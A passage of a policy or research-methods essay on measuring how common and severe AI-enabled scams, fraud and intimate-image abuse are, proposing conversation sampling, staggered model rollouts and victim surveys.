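Bengio and colleagues conclude that harms from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than studies of whole populations, and fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI to manipulate people as "documented but not yet widespread", though it may increase as models improve. They considered evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026.

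Visokay and colleagues could estimate how common AI text is because they took a random sample of pages and knew how often their detectors were wrong. The same method would work badly for misuse, which is much rarer and often impossible to recognise from the text alone. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is malicious and a classifier wrongly flags 1.1% of the others. If researchers believed this error rate was 1%, their estimate of misuse would be more than ten times too high.

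A company could instead take a random sample of conversations, use software to discard the obviously harmless ones, and have investigators examine the rest along with each account's history. If one in 10,000 conversations were malicious, a sample of a million would contain about 100 malicious ones, enough for the company to notice if the rate later halved. The company would have to use the same definition of misuse each time and publish the total number of conversations for each model. Narayanan and Kapoor called in 2023 for companies that host models to release audits of misuse, and for social media platforms to report how much machine-written misinformation they carry.

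To isolate the effect of capability on misuse, a company could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its accounts a few weeks before the rest. If misuse rose more among those accounts, the better model would be the likely cause, since both groups would face the same news, prices and investigators. The company would also have to keep its safeguards equally strict on both models, or the difference in misuse could come from the safeguards.

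Such an experiment would still miss people who use open-weight models, but surveys of victims could capture the harm those people do. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Researchers could ask about fraud in the same way every year, including how much money people lost. Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages, so researchers would have to count all fraud and then compare groups that better models affected differently, such as speakers of English and speakers of languages that older models wrote badly.
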